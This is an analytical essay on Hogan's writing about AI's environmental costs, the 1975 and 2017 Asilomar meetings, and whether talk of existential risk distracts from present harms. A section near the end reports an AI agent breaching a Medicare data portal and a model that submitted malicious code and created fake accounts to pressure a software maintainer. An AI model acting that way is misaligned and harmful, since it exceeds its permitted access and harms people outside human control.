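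The real increase would be smaller, since the forecast included gas, which emits less, and some of the new supply would replace oil from elsewhere. AI also helps energy companies find methane leaks. But Microsoft does not count emissions from a customer's oil in its footprint, so Hogan and Lepage-Richer are right that the usual accounts leave out something important. Those emissions can be roughly estimated with one line of arithmetic, though, which suggests that this part of the problem *is* an accounting problem. Companies can also turn down such work. Google said in 2020 that it would stop building custom AI tools for oil and gas extraction.

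*Will the Data Center Boom Make the Climate Go Bust* (2026), an article in the journal New Labor Forum, calls the investment boom a "massive misdirection of capital" that could have paid for the move away from fossil fuels. It is uncertain whether the money would have gone there. An investor who expects large profits from AI might not settle for the returns on a wind farm, and technology companies are the biggest corporate buyers of renewable power. But data centres compete with other projects for grid connections and electricians, which may delay those projects, and comparing the emissions AI causes with the emissions it saves leaves out that delay.

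### A weather forecast as a counterexample

The claim that all AI intensifies extractivism is hard to apply to the AI system used by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which is funded by its member states. In February 2025, the centre began running the system, trained on decades of past weather data, alongside its conventional model, which solves the equations of atmospheric physics on a supercomputer. The centre says the AI system uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast and is up to 20% more accurate on some measures, including the tracks of tropical cyclones.

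The comparison somewhat overstates the AI system's energy savings. It leaves out the energy for training, and the new system still needs the conventional one to work out the current state of the atmosphere, from which each forecast starts. Since both systems keep running, the AI has so far added slightly to the centre's energy use. Using less energy per forecast also encourages people to make more forecasts. But they would have to make a thousand times as many to cancel a thousandfold saving, and making one doesn't require renting a hyperscale data centre or collecting personal data.

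Hogan and Lepage-Richer could reply that the system still needs chips, and that chips need mines. That is true, but the supercomputer running the physics model needs them too. If any use of minerals counts as intensifying extractivism, their claim applies to every computer and not to AI in particular. If they mean that AI increases extraction compared with what people would otherwise use, the weather system is at least a plausible exception. Their own history of the field includes others, since the rule-based programs of the 1950s and the expert systems of the 1970s were also AI and needed nothing like today's data centres.

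Later in the essay they make a more defensible claim, that policymakers should see AI as "an agenda-setting industry as opposed to a discrete technology". An industry can drive extraction even if some of its techniques save energy. This claim fits the evidence on rising electricity use and oil contracts, and a weather model that uses little energy does not refute it. It also gives policymakers a reason to treat a public forecasting service differently from a company building for a billion chatbot users.

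Hogan's more recent statements are mostly about the industry. In the notes to the July 2025 podcast episode *Con, with Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna*, Hogan (2025) calls AI a "con" whose makers are turning to health and education to recover their costs. The argument in "Extractive AI" holds even if AI is not a con. If the products work, more people will pay for them and companies will build more data centres, so useful AI could do more environmental damage than useless AI.

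In the abstract for a November 2026 lecture at the University of Regina, Hogan (2026, *Event*) proposes thinking of AI data centres as "data refineries", plants that turn people's data into valuable products for big technology companies. Hogan writes that Canadians largely oppose new data centres, while politicians of all parties present AI as inevitable and local facilities as a way to secure "data sovereignty" (roughly, the country's control over its own data). The image of a refinery draws attention to who profits, which carbon accounts do not record. If ownership is the main problem, a publicly owned Canadian data centre should be a large improvement, but it would still need as much water and electricity as a private one of the same design.

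## Space escape, existential risk and who governs AI

Hogan has co-written two papers on the futures that technology leaders imagine, one about leaving Earth and one about making AI safe.

### Giving up on Earth

*Left Behind* (2019) takes its title from a best-selling series of evangelical novels in which God carries believers to Heaven and leaves everyone else on a ruined planet. Roberts and Hogan see a secular version of this story in the projects of rich technologists and government agencies. Their examples are Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, the sealed desert habitat Biosphere 2, NASA's HI-SEAS project (in which six volunteers spent eight months in a simulated Mars colony in Hawai'i), Apple's ring-shaped headquarters, and a National Security Agency control room inspired by *Star Trek*. They argue that these projects reveal an elite that knows its technology cannot save life on Earth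 for most people and is "no longer interested in trying".

Buildings are weak evidence of what their owners believe. Apple's ring-shaped office may show only that the company likes science fiction. Roberts and Hogan themselves contrast the NSA's room with the control room of Project Cybersyn, which Salvador Allende's socialist government built in Chile in the 1970s to manage the economy. Both rooms looked futuristic, but in their account the NSA's concentrated power, while Cybersyn's was meant to give it to workers. Their case against Musk is better because he openly wants to colonise Mars, though that doesn't mean he wants to abandon Earth.

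They also write that Biosphere 2 became a project of "fake science". The charge has some force for its early years, when the oil heir Edward Bass paid for it and the investment banker Steve Bannon, later an adviser to Donald Trump, came in to rescue its finances. It doesn't fit the later research. Bannon had claimed that the site could be used to study rising carbon dioxide, and scientists did so after Columbia University took over in 1996. In 2000, Chris Langdon and colleagues reported from its artificial ocean that corals build their skeletons more slowly as seawater absorbs carbon dioxide. The University of Arizona, which now runs the site, has put its enclosed rainforest through an artificial drought to track how the plants and soil respond.

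It is also hard to reconcile an elite that has given up on Earth with an industry that promises to save it. This is partly explained by their being different people, since we can't infer what Google's sustainability staff believe from Musk's rockets. But Eric Schmidt's bet on AI does resemble the attitude that Roberts and Hogan describe, that it is "too late to come together for collective decision-making". Schmidt has given up on politics and still expects to fix the climate on Earth. Pessimism about politics is therefore a sounder link between plans for space escape and promises to fix the climate than any wish to leave.

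### From gene splicing to AI principles

In "Getting democracy wrong", Blue and Hogan examine a more ordinary way of controlling the future, which is writing its rules. They begin in 1972, when the biochemist Paul Berg and colleagues at Stanford proposed splicing DNA from a monkey virus into a virus that infects *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists worried about the hazards. In 1974 a committee led by Berg called for a halt to such research until scientists understood the dangers better, which led to the first voluntary moratorium in molecular biology.

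In February 1975, about 140 scientists and a few lawyers and journalists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to agree on how research could resume. They settled on containment, the use of physical and biological barriers to keep altered organisms inside the laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health turned this into funding guidelines the next year.

Berg thought the meeting succeeded because it stuck to plausible risks that experts could deal with. Critics thought this focus was too narrow. According to Issues in Science and Technology's *CRISPR Democracy*, the organisers excluded ethics and biosecurity from the agenda, and the scientists did not consider what would happen if someone released modified organisms on purpose. Genetically modified crops later caused bitter disputes around the world. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public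 policy. And they were making it in private."

Blue and Hogan report that when many of the original organisers met again 25 years later, the group agreed that the model no longer suited biotechnology, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves.

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, held its own invitation-only meeting at Asilomar. It produced 23 voluntary principles for AI, which thousands of people and organisations have since signed. Blue and Hogan make three charges against them:

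1. The principles promote longtermism and draw attention away from harms that researchers have already documented, including surveillance, racism and environmental damage.
2. The process restricted public participation. The institute published the results, but people outside the meeting had no say in the agenda.
3. The whole exercise entrenched industry control. Publicly funded scientists led the 1975 meeting, while wealthy people and institutions with a financial interest in AI ran this one.

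The first charge is only partly fair. The 23 principles fall into three groups, and five are in the group on longer-term issues. Others cover privacy, shared prosperity and an arms race in autonomous weapons. Blue and Hogan read the principle that AI should benefit as many people as possible as a sign of longtermist thinking, but most charities could endorse it. They missed a better objection, which is that none of the principles mentions energy, water or climate, the subjects of most of Hogan's other work.

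They also criticize the scientists who met in 1975 for focusing too narrowly on risks they understood, and the AI researchers who met in 2017 for looking too far beyond such risks. These criticisms are compatible if their underlying objection is that a small group chose the questions both times. But then a meeting of the same people about algorithmic bias would have been nearly as bad, and longtermism matters less to the argument than the paper suggests.

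### Who was at the meeting

Blue and Hogan write that more than 1,000 people attended the conference. *Beneficial AI 2017* (Conn, 2017), the organisers' account, lists about 157, and IIIM, an Icelandic AI institute whose director attended, gives 150. The smaller number helps Blue and Hogan's case, because a group that size is even less like the general public.

Their list of absent critics also contains errors. They name Meredith Whittaker, now president of the messaging service Signal, among the AI ethics scholars missing from the conference, but she is in the group photograph. Kate Crawford, whom they cite on environmental damage, sat on a panel about law with Sam Altman of OpenAI. Anthony Romero of the American Civil Liberties Union and Steve Goose of Human Rights Watch spoke on another panel. The paper also lists the Distributed AI Research Institute as absent, but the computer scientist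 Timnit Gebru did not found it until 2021. Including a few critics among many AI researchers and executives falls far short of public participation, but the organisers did not exclude all critics.

The paper also misdescribes effective altruism as a belief in creating wealth for the public good and wrongly attributes it to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Effective altruists use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. Some take well-paid jobs to give more away, but creating wealth is not the movement's central idea. Its best-known founders are the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord, while Bostrom is known for work on existential risk. All three attended the 2017 meeting, so the correct history would have supported the paper's argument just as well.

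The third charge is the best supported. Conn thanks Musk, who had co-founded OpenAI, and the technology investor Jaan Tallinn among the sponsors. Executives and researchers from Google, DeepMind, Facebook, IBM, Apple and OpenAI filled much of the programme. University researchers made up much of the organising committee, so it is too strong to say that everyone behind the meeting had a financial interest. But Berg had warned in 2008 that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late" for this kind of self-governance. AI was close to that point in 2017.

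The drafting method also favoured agreement among insiders. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) explains that the organisers surveyed attendees beforehand, revised the text in small groups, and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported. Such a high threshold tends to remove anything a company would refuse to sign, which may be why Blue and Hogan find so many of the principles vague. Even so, the computer scientist Dan Weld, who signed, called the implied worry about superhuman AI "a distraction" from job losses and other more immediate problems. The institute published his remark on its website in 2017, seven years before Hogan made the same complaint.

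Blue and Hogan want more people involved in governing AI, but warn that consultation can replace political struggle. They also call for public debate about what AI is for, stronger powers to stop harmful uses, and a transfer of AI profits to "public commons". They don't say which body would collect the profits or how it would decide between communities that disagree. Stopping harmful uses is the most practical of these demands, and many people worried about existential risk now share it.

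### The pause letter and its critics

In March 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, the institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for six months, which gathered more than 30,000 signatures. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues replied within days. As Blue and Hogan summarise it, they objected that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" oversell the software and shift responsibility away from the companies that build it. They also disliked the letter's hope of giving society "a chance to adapt", because it implied that the public could not direct how AI develops.

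Hogan sides with AI ethics researchers such as Gebru, Bender and Whittaker, but is wary of the voluntary AI ethics principles that companies sign. Blue and Hogan say they do not oppose principles as such, but they cite Google's firing of Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who both worked on AI ethics there, as an example of how little principles can achieve.

Blue and Hogan treat the pause letter as one more case of industry expecting to govern itself. That is hard to reconcile with the letter's call for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop quickly. They also point out that a pause conflicts with the industry's need for profit. They were right to doubt that it would happen, but asking companies to halt their most valuable work seems an unlikely way to entrench those companies' control.

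The Future of Life Institute has since moved further from voluntary principles. In February 2026 its president, Max Tegmark, said that people's safety and rights must not be "at the mercy of a company's internal policy" and asked lawmakers to set legal limits, according to an institute notice. In September it co-sponsored a forum where ministers and UN officials called for negotiations on a binding agreement on autonomous weapons. Blue and Hogan's criticism therefore fits the 2017 principles much better than it fits the institute today.

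Parts of the industry see existential risk as an obstacle. Lovely reports in *My Cover Story in Jacobin* that the investor Marc Andreessen's 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" listed "existential risk", "sustainability" and "tech ethics" as enemies of progress. Other executives have signed warnings about extinction, and some may find such warnings useful, but Andreessen's opposition suggests that the idea does not always serve the industry.

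### Does existential risk distract from present harm?

In "Extractive AI", Hogan and Lepage-Richer say that talk of existential risk does "little but distract" governments and the public from environmental harm, and that the long-term risks are "highly hypothetical".

These are separate claims, and they offer little argument for the second. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, who reviewed 81 papers on the assumptions behind AI existential risk, call the plausibility of AI escaping human control "highly contested", which falls short of dismissing it. Critics can also reject longtermism and still worry about the long term. Müller and Spielkamp, writing for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, criticise longtermist "abstractions" but say they take long-term risks seriously.

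The claim about distraction is easier to test. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain. Some participants read five news items about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. The items about existential risk made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently reduce their concern about present harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe throughout.

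One contrary result came from the second study, in which people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for running many tests, and the larger third study found no such drop.

We can infer little about lawmakers from the experiments. A survey respondent can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee has a limited number of days for hearings, and a day spent on rogue AI can't be spent on data-centre water use. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, likewise concludes that the experiments are evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals but leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention. The present harms that Hoes and Gilardi name in their paper include bias, misinformation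 and job losses, but not environmental damage.

Money could bring existential risk to lawmakers' attention without changing public opinion. Jacob Metcalf of the research institute Data & Society told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that effective altruist and longtermist non-profits spend $10 million a year on fellowships in the US Congress. If that is right, they have a lot of influence over a small number of offices. But to prove that this distracts lawmakers from other problems, one would have to show, for instance, that a bill on data-centre water use stalled because the staff who might have drafted it were working on existential risk.

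In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, the philosophers Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of distraction in politics and business. They broke the distraction argument into steps: talk of existential risk increases investment in AI, lets executives dominate policy debates, allows companies to steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future risks. They found little evidence that the talk causes any of these. ChatGPT, for example, is a simpler explanation for the investment boom. They also note that California's governor signed several laws on present problems such as deepfakes but vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

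Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so the paper is not neutral, but its California example does count against the distraction argument. Its weakness as a reply to Hogan is that the present harms it discusses, such as deepfakes, do not include those of data centres. Lawmakers could act on all the harms in the paper and still neglect water and electricity use. Swoboda and colleagues also concede that existential risk may distract people to some extent.

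Hogan may be right about how to persuade people even if the distraction argument fails. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that warnings about extinction have not produced lasting public action on AI, and that concern rises when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. But if extinction warnings move so few people, they are unlikely to draw many away from other causes.

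### When AI agents misbehave

Incidents in 2026 have made it harder to separate present harms from future risks. Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June and that the government did not learn of it until September. The breach was both a privacy failure by a powerful company, as an AI ethics researcher would describe it, and a small example of a system acting outside human control, as an AI safety researcher would.

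A test in July gives some support to each side. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The testers had left internet access on and cybersecurity safeguards off, which looks like poor oversight. But when they replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real, unrelated person, it attacked just as often. Better supervision could have contained the behaviour, but the lack of it doesn't explain why the model attacked.

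Hogan took up the subject in an August 2026 podcast episode, "Rogue", with the writer Eryk Salvaggio. In the episode notes, Hogan asks when AI is really "going rogue" and when its makers have been careless, and suggests the answer probably won't surprise listeners. But Hogan also writes that one can disbelieve the companies' "doom-hype" and "still be a bit worried about where this is all taking us". This allows for more concern about the future than "Extractive AI" did in 2024.

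### The trouble with calling it hype

Some of Hogan's allies on the left think "hype" is the wrong target. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer define hype as a promise that AI can do something it can't. They agree there is plenty of it, but argue that ending it would solve hardly any problems. They give the example of the US State Department using AI to find foreign students whose visas it can cancel, where false matches still serve a government that wants more deportations and more fear. They also argue that an employer can use the threat of AI to hold down wages even if the software does the job worse, much as cheap furniture took over a market without being better made.

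Blix and Glimmer list "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they criticise, although the version published in the magazine Liberal Currents, *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, omits it. They do not defend claims of existential risk, and they deny that language models can plot or scheme. Still, their argument exposes a gap in Hogan's. A company might exaggerate a real danger to make its product sound powerful, so explaining why executives like to talk about extinction does not establish how likely it is.

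Their criticism applies mainly to Hogan's use of words such as "con" and "doom-hype". "Extractive AI" comes close to what they want when it describes AI as an "agenda-setting industry", because that description is about who uses the technology and for what, whether or not it works.

### Limits on data centres as common ground

Critics of AI's environmental damage and people afraid of advanced AI can oppose data centres together. In December 2025 the US senator Bernie Sanders called for a moratorium on building AI data centres, arguing that it would give democracy a chance to catch up with the technology. The proposal resembles the 2023 pause letter, but it applies to buildings, which are much easier to inspect than training runs. It would also leave the decision with elected politicians, as Blue and Hogan would prefer.

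The two groups would soon disagree about exemptions. People worried about water would care most about a desert data centre that uses a lot of it, even a small one running office software, while people worried about losing control of AI would care most about the largest training sites, including one that runs entirely on hydroelectric power in a cold, wet region.
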